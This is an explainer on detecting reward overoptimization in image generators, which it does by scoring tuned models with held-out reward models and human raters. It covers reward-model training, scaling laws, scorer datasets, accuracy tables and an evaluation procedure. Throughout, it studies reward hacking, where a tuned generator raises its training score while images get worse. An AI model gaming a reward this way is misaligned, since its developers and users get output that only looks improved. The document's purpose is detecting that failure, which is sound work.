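# Cross-reward evaluation: testing image generators for overoptimization with held-out reward models and human raters

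## What the test is for

Cross-reward evaluation tests whether a text-to-image model has been overoptimized. Developers often finish such a model by tuning it to raise its score from a reward model, a second network meant to predict which images people will like. The score can keep rising while the images get worse. To check for this, an evaluator scores the tuned model's images with other reward models that weren't used in the tuning, and usually asks people to rate the images as well.

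### Making an image, scoring it, raising the score

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models or flow models. A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have corrupted with random noise, a little at each step until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate, it starts from pure noise $x_T$ and produces a slightly cleaner $x_{T-1}$, then $x_{T-2}$, and so on down to the finished image $x_0$. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, each step is a draw from a Gaussian,

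$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(x_{t-1};\,\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ the network's weights. Another random seed gives another starting noise, and so another image for the same prompt. A flow model reaches the same end by a straighter road. As *Pref-GRPO* (2025) sets out the recipe, developers take a real image and a sample of noise, define intermediate points between them, and train the network to predict the velocity that carries a point along the path. Generation then follows that velocity from noise to image, with no fresh randomness on the way. Neither training objective contains a term for whether anyone likes the result.

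That term comes from a scorer: any model that gives an image, or an image with its prompt, a number meant to reflect quality or preference. A learned reward model is a scorer that its developers have fitted to human choices. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images for each prompt. A ranking of $k$ images yields up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and on each pair the scorer $f_\theta$ pays a penalty for failing to put the preferred image ahead:

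$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(T,x_i,x_j)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(f_\theta(T,x_i)-f_\theta(T,x_j)\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is the image people preferred, $x_j$ is the other image, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in scores into the probability that a person would pick $x_i$. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When $x_i$ scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) still presents this as the standard loss.

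The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A raw score therefore means little by itself, and a gain of 0.1 on one scorer can't be compared with a gain of 0.1 on another. The loss also constrains the scorer only through the pairs in the dataset. The scorer still assigns scores to images unlike any in those pairs, even though the loss doesn't directly constrain those scores.

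The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n, which draws $n$ images for a prompt and keeps the one the scorer rates highest, without changing the generator. Reward fine-tuning updates the generator's weights, and one family of methods does this by passing gradients through the scorer. Xu and colleagues noticed that in a 40-step generation, their scorer could separate good images from bad ones after about step 30. Their method therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back into the generator.

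The other family is reinforcement learning, which treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward only for the final image. In the variant called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the algorithm restates each reward as its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations, and training makes the steps behind above-average images more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) brought this to flow models by making their deterministic sampling random, since reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from. The objective, which *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) writes out step by step, comes in outline to

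$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[R(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the tuned generator for moving away from a reference distribution, normally that of the base model (the generator before tuning). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned distribution has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Proxy, gold and overoptimization

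The training reward is the scorer whose output the tuning raises. It is a proxy for true quality, which nobody can compute. The gold is whatever an evaluation takes as true quality, whether human judgement or a substitute for it. Overoptimization is optimization past the point where further gains on the training reward stop improving true quality or start to harm it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, use the word in this sense and call reward models "mere proxy objectives". Many image papers call much the same thing "reward hacking". *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores going up while people judge the images to be of lower quality or to show undesirable patterns. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, a generator tuned on one preference scorer, HPSv3, produces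 an image that earns a high score but violates specific demands of its prompt.

Charting this with people as the gold standard is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a language reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Because all the proxy's training labels came from the gold model, a gap between the two could only be the proxy's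 failure to learn its target.

They plotted gold score against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the distance the language model had travelled from its starting point, and fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

$R$ is zero for the untuned model, $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight above) determines how fast the gain disappears. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, though Gao and colleagues note that their formula cannot be right very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly in proportion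 to $d$, so someone watching only the training reward would not have seen the decline.

The best-of-n fit deserves more trust than most fitted curves because it held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues settled on the parabola with data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats of divergence, and only then ran the experiment out to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The divergence for best-of-n depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before they failed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, which makes $d$ a poor scale for comparing methods. The two looked more alike when plotted against proxy score.

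The KL penalty did not help in this experiment. It stopped the language model earlier on the same curve, without raising the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their settings. *Flow-GRPO* reports that, with a suitable penalty, a tuned image model matched the high reward of an unpenalized one and kept its image quality, though training took longer. The two studies used different models and measures of quality, so neither result refutes the other, but using a KL penalty is not a reason to skip cross-reward evaluation.

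Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls at all, and the explanation matters for images. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both Gaussian and both measured from their own averages, with variances $v_{\text{gold}}$ and $v_{\text{noise}}$. Then answers to which the proxy gives a score of $\hat x$ have, on average, a gold score of

$$\frac{v_{\text{gold}}}{v_{\text{gold}}+v_{\text{noise}}}\;\hat x.$$

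Some of the selection is wasted on noise, but the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. This kind of noise can flatten the gold curve but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what happens outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes answers to lengths where longer is no longer better.

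*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later reproduced the pattern qualitatively with open-source models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the best achievable gold score depends on $M$, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. They derive an upper bound proportional to $\sqrt{\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is the divergence budget and $p$ reflects how far comparisons carry over between prompts. In their experiments the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Growth is very slow in either case. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 percent. More preference data postpones the peak but doesn't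 remove it, and there is no universal safe amount of tuning for an evaluator to rely on.

All of this depends on treating a model's output as the truth. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n=10$, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. At $n=30{,}000$, it chose a rambling sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that it might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated.

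### From a known gold to a second opinion

Researchers have built synthetic gold rewards for diffusion models too. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) tunes on a learned reward and plots the true rewards of the samples. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) uses a synthetic ground truth for text-to-image generation, made by putting a randomly initialized output layer on an image classifier. This ground truth can be computed exactly, but it is a random function of the image and has nothing to do with whether people would like it.

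An ordinary image evaluation uses a held-out scorer, one that was not used to train the generator or choose its settings. That scorer did not label the training reward's data. The two may have learned from the ratings of different people, who saw different images and followed different instructions, so a gap between their scores mixes the training reward's mistakes with legitimate differences in what each measures. The held-out scorer is also an imperfect proxy for human judgment. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term "cross-reward generalization" in this setting, therefore describe such generalization as a proxy for evaluating overoptimization.

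A real improvement in the images should raise their scores on any competent scorer, while exploiting a weakness peculiar to one scorer should not raise scores on the others. So if the training reward climbs while the held-out scores stall or fall, the generator is probably exploiting a weakness in the training reward. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) applies this reasoning by tuning several methods until their aesthetic scores approach 6.0, then comparing them on the remaining metrics.

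The held-out scorer has to be competent at the quality being tested. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) treats a gain on the kind of metric used in training, without a gain on other kinds, as a direct manifestation of reward hacking. It often is, but a generator tuned to put the right objects in the picture may get better at that while making duller images. A scorer of beauty would then give it lower scores even though it had improved at what it was tuned to do.

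The deeper assumption is that the scorers err differently. Write the training reward as $s=q+e_s$ and the held-out scorer as $h=q+e_h$, with $q$ the true quality and the $e$ terms their errors, all on one scale. Keep the Gaussian model above, with quality independent of both errors. Selecting images one unit higher on the training reward then raises true quality, on average, by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e_s)},\quad\text{and the held-out score by}\quad\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(e_s,e_h)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e_s)}.$$

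The held-out scorer overstates the improvement by exactly the covariance term. If quality and the training reward's error each have variance 1, the true gain is 0.5, and a covariance of 0.5 makes it look like 0.75. The variance of the held-out scorer's own error doesn't affect the expected result, so even a mediocre scorer gives the right average over enough images if its mistakes are unrelated to the training reward's. A more accurate scorer that shares those mistakes will still overstate the gain. This toy model describes selection among ordinary images. Far from the training data, where the worst exploits lie, errors may not be Gaussian or independent of quality, but a mistake that both scorers make will mislead the evaluator there too.

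Two pairs of images that Kim and colleagues chose to illustrate failures show both situations. For the prompt "an apple and a deer", ImageReward and a scorer built on BLIP-2 gave the higher score to the image people had marked as bad, while PickScore and CLIP scored the good one higher. An evaluator who had tuned on ImageReward could have caught that mistake with PickScore. For "a book and a teddy bear", all four scorers gave the bad image the higher score.

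## The image scorers and what each was trained on

In the apple-and-deer example, the two scorers built on BLIP-family networks picked the wrong image, and the two built on CLIP-family networks picked the right one. One hand-picked pair of images is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check a scorer's training data and backbone (the pretrained network that developers fine-tune into a scorer) before using the scorer as a second opinion.

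### Scorers without preference comparisons

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained it on captioned images from the web so that each image's vector would lie close to its caption's vector. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between a prompt's vector and an image's vector. It uses no human preference data, so it measures whether the image contains what the prompt describes and reflects the image's quality only incidentally. Of CLIP's several sizes, the most relevant here is CLIP-H (ViT-H/14), which the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images.

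The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and predicts how highly people would rate an image, using a small network on top of the smaller CLIP-L. An attractive picture of the wrong subject can still score well. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the predictor's training ratings came from AVA, where people scored photographs, and Simulacra, where they scored generated images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found in *HPSv3* that the open-source predictor was strongly biased toward oil painting, and retrained it on 20,000 newly annotated images before using it. The predictor also helped to clean Stable Diffusion's training data, so its scores had some influence on a popular family of generators before anyone tuned them on a reward.

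### The scorers of 2023

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a vision-language network. It combines image and text features through cross-attention before computing a score, whereas CLIPScore only compares separately computed image and text vectors. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. A professional annotation company supplied the raters, most of whom had at least a college-level education. They rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the images. After two months, there were valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, or 136,892 pairs. With about 8,000 training prompts, BLIP reached 65.1 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent for CLIP. BLIP needed only 1,000 prompts to match that CLIP result.

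PickScore's developers didn't hire raters. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, put up a web app where anyone could type a prompt, see two images and choose one or declare a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user went on choosing. These users knew what they had wanted when they wrote the prompt, which a hired rater can only guess. The training set held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H on them, keeping its form:

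$$s(c,x)=\lambda\,E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x),\qquad \hat p_1=\frac{e^{s(c,x_1)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)}+e^{s(c,x_2)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ an image, $\lambda$ a learned scale, and $\hat p_1$ the predicted probability that the user picks the first image. The target is 1 or 0 when the user made a choice and 0.5 for a tie, so ties pull the two scores together. Ma and colleagues show algebraically that, without ties, this loss is the same as ImageReward's. The scorers therefore differ much more in data and backbone than in training objective. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than plain CLIP-H did, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, likewise describe PickScore as mainly capturing aesthetic appeal.

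HPSv2 also starts from CLIP-H, but Wu and colleagues went back to paid raters. They used 50 labellers and seven checkers, none with specialist training in art. The score reflects their instructions to raters, which were to choose the more attractive, better-formed image over one that follows the prompt more closely, and to let the prompt decide only when the images are about equally appealing. For "a cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines rank a well-formed cat with elf ears instead of horns above a distorted, blurry alternative.

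The prompts came from DiffusionDB and from COCO, a set of captions for everyday photographs. DiffusionDB prompts are full of style words, and about 28.5 percent contain "artstation", the name of an art website, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each one as a plain sentence. They report 798,090 choices in total. The training set supplies 645,090 of these, because one labeller ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images for the same prompt, and each ranking gives six pairs. The other 153,000 come from the test set, where ten people each judged the same 15,300 pairs.

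Evaluators will also encounter HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Wu and colleagues' paper documents only HPSv2, so its data counts and accuracies shouldn't be applied to v2.1. An evaluation should record which version it used.

### MPS, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward

A single overall score doesn't show whether people liked an image for its colours or for how well it matched the prompt. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two with the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). Three annotators rated both images in each of 918,315 pairs from one to five on aesthetics, detail, alignment with the prompt and overall quality. MPS extracts features with CLIP. Besides the image and prompt, it takes a list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity", that represents the quality to be judged. It compares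 those words with the words of the prompt to determine which parts of the prompt the image features can attend to, so one network can give the same image a separate score for each quality.

Ma and colleagues changed the backbone for HPSv3, replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. (Ban and colleagues name the backbone as Qwen2.5-VL, but the developers' own account is the safer one.) HPSv3 predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\omega$ for each image instead of a single number, and averages the usual preference probability over both distributions:

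$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\iint\sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal N(r_1;\mu_1,\omega_1)\,\mathcal N(r_2;\mu_2,\omega_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

A large spread pulls the probability towards 0.5, so a mislabelled pair distorts training less. The gain over the ordinary loss was 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic's test data and less than one point on the three other test sets.

The new dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons. It adds high-quality photographs, newer generators and choices that Midjourney users made on Discord. Ma and colleagues also collected their own annotations, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair. These annotators first had to pass a test against the answers of professional artists, and were instructed to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the prompt together. Only pairs with a confidence of at least 95 percent went into training, so the labels were clean but few of these pairs were close calls.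 HPSv3 also uses a different scale from its predecessor, HPSv2. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores about 27 on HPSv2, and the best generator in that scorer's original benchmark scores about 28. On HPSv3, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores −0.24 and the generator Kolors scores 10.55.

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that outputs its judgments as text. Wang, Zang and colleagues (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025) fine-tuned it on about 236,000 examples to pick the better of two images or score a single image, depending on the instruction. The examples also cover video and question answering about images, and only 36,000 pairs and 32,700 single-image ratings concern generated images.

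| Scorer | Backbone | Prompts | Images | Human judgements | What the score responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, several sizes | Web captions | Web images | None | Match between words and picture |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L | Not used | Photographs and generated images | Ratings of single images | Looks alone, with a taste for oil painting |
| ImageReward | BLIP | DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion, from DiffusionDB | 136,892 pairs from trained annotators, who rated and then ranked | Prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness |
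| PickScore | CLIP-H | Web users' own | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal | 583,747 choices or ties by the prompts' authors | Users' liking, mainly aesthetic |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-H | DiffusionDB rewritten by ChatGPT; COCO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, COCO photographs | 798,090 choices by contractors, 645,090 of them for training | Looks and soundness first, prompt second |
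| MPS | CLIP | DiffusionDB, PromptHero, an in-house design platform, GPT-4 | Kolors, Openjourney, several Stable Diffusion versions, DeepFloyd IF | 918,315 pairs, each judged by three crowd workers on four qualities | The quality that the evaluator selects |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | HPDv2, JourneyDB, Midjourney users, captions of photographs | Older and newer generators, Midjourney, photographs | 1.17 million pairs, plus earlier datasets | Detail, artistry, aesthetics and prompt together |
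| UnifiedReward | A vision-language model | From its component datasets | Several generators | 36,000 pairs and 32,700 ratings for image generation | What the instruction asks for |

### The family tree

PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from the same CLIP-H model with almost the same settings: 4,000 training steps, batches of 128 pairs, 500 warm-up steps, and learning rates of 3 and 3.3 millionths. Wu and colleagues froze the earliest layers of HPSv2, but otherwise the two differ in their preference data. The first HPS (now often called HPSv1) is also a fine-tuned CLIP, which Wu's team trained on 25,000 choices by Discord users. MPS is a fine-tuned CLIP with an extra attention module, and the aesthetic predictor uses features from CLIP-L. An evaluator who tunes on PickScore and then checks with HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor therefore has three held-out scorers, but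 all three rely on CLIP backbones, as PickScore does.

ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are outside the CLIP family, as is a newer scorer from *DiT-Reward*. In that paper, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, into a scorer. They add a small amount of noise to the finished image, run it through the generator with its prompt, and train a small network to predict a score from the generator's internal features. Two of the scorer's three frozen text encoders are still CLIP encoders, and it shares a backbone with any generator fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

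The scorers group differently by the source of their prompts. ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS all draw on DiffusionDB, but ImageReward's raters saw the original wording, HPSv2's saw ChatGPT's rewrites, and MPS added other sources. HPSv3 reuses HPSv2's prompts. Pick-a-Pic's prompts are independent of these because they came from its own users, but its examples are skewed toward frequently repeated prompts. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up only 4.7 percent of its distinct prompts but 34.9 percent of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues had anticipated this problem and gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred.

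Stable Diffusion and its derivatives made all the images used to train ImageReward, HPSv1 and PickScore, 60 percent of those used for MPS, and just under half of those used for HPSv2. The derivatives include Openjourney, counted in the MPS figure, and Dreamlike Photoreal, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 that supplied some of PickScore's images. Published tables are not always a reliable guide to image sources. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute ImageReward's images to six diffusion and autoregressive models, but Xu and colleagues took the training images from DiffusionDB. The six appear to be the generators that Xu and colleagues ranked in a separate evaluation.

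HPSv3's training mixture combines 652,000 pairs from the new dataset and 150,000 from Midjourney with 250,000 filtered from HPSv2's dataset, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward. The three older datasets supply 720,000 of the 1.52 million pairs, or 47 percent. Yang and colleagues used the same mixture for DiT-Reward to isolate the effect of the backbone. Both scorers are newer and more accurate than PickScore, but neither is an independent check on a generator tuned with PickScore, because both were trained on a large sample of the same users' choices.

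UnifiedReward's training data includes 25,600 pairs from a "Human Preference Dataset (HPD)", which is a different dataset from those of the same name behind HPSv1 and HPSv2. Wang and colleagues describe it as having 700,000 votes on pairs of images, and the follow-up, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), credits an HPD of the same size to Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024). The other sources for image generation are EvalMuse, where at least three annotators scored each image, and a small set called Open-Image-Preferences. None of the three is an older scorer's dataset, so by this measure UnifiedReward is the most independent of the later scorers, although the prompts or generators behind its data may still overlap with those behind the other scorers' data.

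### How they do on each other's test data

Preference accuracy is the share of image pairs on which a scorer picks the image that people picked. In the 2023 results on Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore reached 70.5 percent, the first HPS 66.7 and ImageReward 61.1, with chance at 56.8. Chance is above 50 percent because of how Kirstain and colleagues treat ties. A scorer gets one point for matching the user's label, which may be "tie", and half a point when only one of the label and the prediction is a tie. It predicts a tie when its probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which Kirstain and colleagues chose for each scorer on separate validation data.

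If a fraction $\tau$ of the labels are ties, always answering "tie" scores $\tau+\tfrac12(1-\tau)=\tfrac12(1+\tau)$, which is 56.8 percent when 13.6 percent of the labels are ties. The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8, as expected if its best threshold labeled every example a tie. The test set has only 500 examples, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about two points. PickScore clearly beats ImageReward, but its lead over HPS is less certain.

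Yang and colleagues published a newer comparison in June 2026. Most of its figures for the older scorers match those in Ma and colleagues' paper. The columns are the test sets of four preference datasets, and all figures are percentages.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
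| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS (first version) | 66.7 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

Ma and colleagues reported 72.8 percent for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, which would have beaten PickScore on PickScore's own data. Yang and colleagues got 65.1 percent when they ran the released model under the official Pick-a-Pic protocol. A different treatment of ties could explain part of the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. The second figure is the better one to use because it comes from running a known protocol on the model that evaluators can download. By that figure, PickScore still leads on Pick-a-Pic, even though HPSv3 was trained on 350,000 pairs from that dataset.

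PickScore does best on the data its own users supplied and drops to 61.6 percent on ImageReward's. The table can't show whether that comes from its data or its backbone, but an experiment by Ma and colleagues can. They trained the HPSv3 architecture separately on each of three older datasets:

| Training data | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6 | 61.0 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
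| ImageReward | 64.4 | 65.5 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| HPDv2 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 82.3 | 66.6 |

Each version outperformed the others on the test set that matched its training data. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic scored within a point of the original PickScore on all four tests, even though its backbone was far larger and newer. A scorer's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whose preferences it was trained on, and high accuracy on the matching test set is weak evidence of accuracy on others.

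The last column matters most for testing a current generator, because HPDv3 has the most recent images. None of the scorers from 2023 and 2024 gets above 66 percent there. The large backbone alone reached only 66.6 percent, as the second table shows, and new data alone reached 63.5 percent when Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-H under the same conditions as HPSv3. Accuracy rose to 76.9 percent only when they combined the two. However, HPSv3's training data came from the same source as this test, so part of its lead may disappear on images from another source.

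The HPDv2 column makes almost every scorer look better than it is. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, gets 76.8 percent there and beats ImageReward, as one might expect when the raters' instructions put looks first. However, the results depend on who ran the test. Wu and colleagues measured 76.8 percent for the aesthetic predictor and 65.1 for a CLIP score, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured 72.6 and 71.2 on the same dataset. HPSv2's own 83.3 is also slightly too high, because its developers chose their training settings by accuracy on this test set.

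Much of the high accuracy on HPDv2 also comes from easy pairs. Wu and colleagues break down HPSv2's results by generator. HPSv2 agreed with people 98.8 percent of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 72.0 percent of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Comparing a generator before and after reward tuning is usually closer to the second case, so an evaluator should expect accuracy nearer 72 percent than 83 percent.

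## Running a cross-reward test

A cross-reward test compares average scores over hundreds of images, so random scoring mistakes largely cancel out. A scorer that picks the wrong image in more than a quarter of close pairs can therefore still show whether a generator has improved. Bias from choices made after seeing the scores doesn't cancel out, so the evaluator should make most decisions about the test before training.

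1. Choose the training reward and the held-out scorers, and record the version of each.
2. Choose the evaluation prompts, including some that training won't use, and fix the random seeds and sampler settings.
3. Generate images with the base model and score them with every scorer.
4. Tune the generator and save checkpoints (copies of its weights) throughout the run.
5. Generate images from each checkpoint with the same prompts, seeds and settings.
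6. Score all of these images with every scorer, and keep the images so that people can look at them later.
7. Plot the held-out score against the training reward, with one point per checkpoint.

### Keeping the held-out scorers out of training

The first step is to identify the training reward, because it determines which other scorers are useful checks. For a generator tuned on PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward are better checks than HPSv2, which has the same backbone as PickScore, or HPSv3, which was trained on some of the same data.

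A scorer is held out only if nothing in training depends on it. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) tunes generators on the aesthetic predictor, on PickScore, and on the two combined. It evaluates human preference and prompt alignment with those two scorers plus ImageReward and CLIPScore. For generators tuned on the combined reward, only the last two are held out.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has a less obvious leak. The method ranks each batch of images separately by the training reward, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. It then applies the KL penalty only to the images that the training reward ranks far higher than the other two scorers do, about a tenth of the batch. The results table lists both auxiliary scorers under "unseen tasks". The method never tries to raise their scores directly, but their scores affect which images it penalizes, so only PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3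 count as held out. ImageReward would also stop being held out if a developer tried five learning rates and kept the run with the best ImageReward score.

### Prompts, seeds and sampler settings

A held-out score can be low because the scorer changed or because the prompts changed. Clark, Vicol and colleagues tested these causes separately in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They tuned one generator on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts and scored it, still with HPSv2, on prompts from HPSv2's own dataset. They tuned another on PickScore and scored it with HPSv2. The gains carried over well to new prompts and "fairly well" to the new scorer. An evaluator can separate the two causes in the same way by running every scorer on both the training prompts and unseen ones.

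Using the same seed gives the base model and each checkpoint the same starting noise. If the sampler adds noise during sampling, the seed has to fix that too. Every tuned image then has an untuned counterpart, and the evaluator can average the differences prompt by prompt. Comparing within prompts matters because some prompts allow much higher rewards than others, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* found for one scorer.

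The sampler setting most likely to distort the results is the guidance scale. Many generators make each step's prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerate the difference, and the guidance scale controls by how much. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, scored an untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3. It got 5.38 at a guidance scale of 2.0 and 8.68 at 4.5, with no change to its weights. They also tuned the model with a method called FlowDPO, which learns from preference pairs, in this case pairs about rendering text correctly:

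| HPSv3 score | Guidance 2.0 | Guidance 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 5.38 | 8.68 |
| After FlowDPO | 7.18 | 6.83 |
| Change | +1.80 | −1.85 |

The same tuning appears to clearly improve the model at one guidance scale and clearly damage it at the other. Clark and colleagues found that an earlier gradient-based method did about equally well with and without guidance during training. They suggest that tuning may compensate for missing guidance, which could explain the difference. If so, the base model could have achieved part of the gain at 2.0 with a higher guidance scale. An evaluator should therefore test at the scale users will use, and also score the base model at a few other scales.

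Training also uses random seeds, so two runs with identical settings can give different results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of language models, plots the gold score and KL divergence of individual seeds. Plotting each seed is better than showing only an average, because averaging runs that peak at different points can produce a curve with no clear peak.

### The evaluation that gave the test its name

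Zhang and colleagues ran their cross-reward evaluation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared their own methods, TDPO and TDPO-R, with AlignProp, which passes gradients through the scorer, and with two versions of DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method. TDPO and TDPO-R estimate a separate reward for each denoising step instead of relying only on the final image's reward. TDPO-R also periodically resets part of the network that makes those estimates.

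Their plots put the training reward on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical axis. They treat a decline or a slow rise in the held-out score, as the training reward increases, as the typical sign of overoptimization. They used three pairings:

| Training reward | Held-out scorer | Training prompts | Backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | 45 animal names | CLIP-L and BLIP |
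| HPSv2 | PickScore | 802 prompts from HPSv2's dataset | CLIP-H for both |
| PickScore | HPSv2 | The same 45 animal names | CLIP-H for both |

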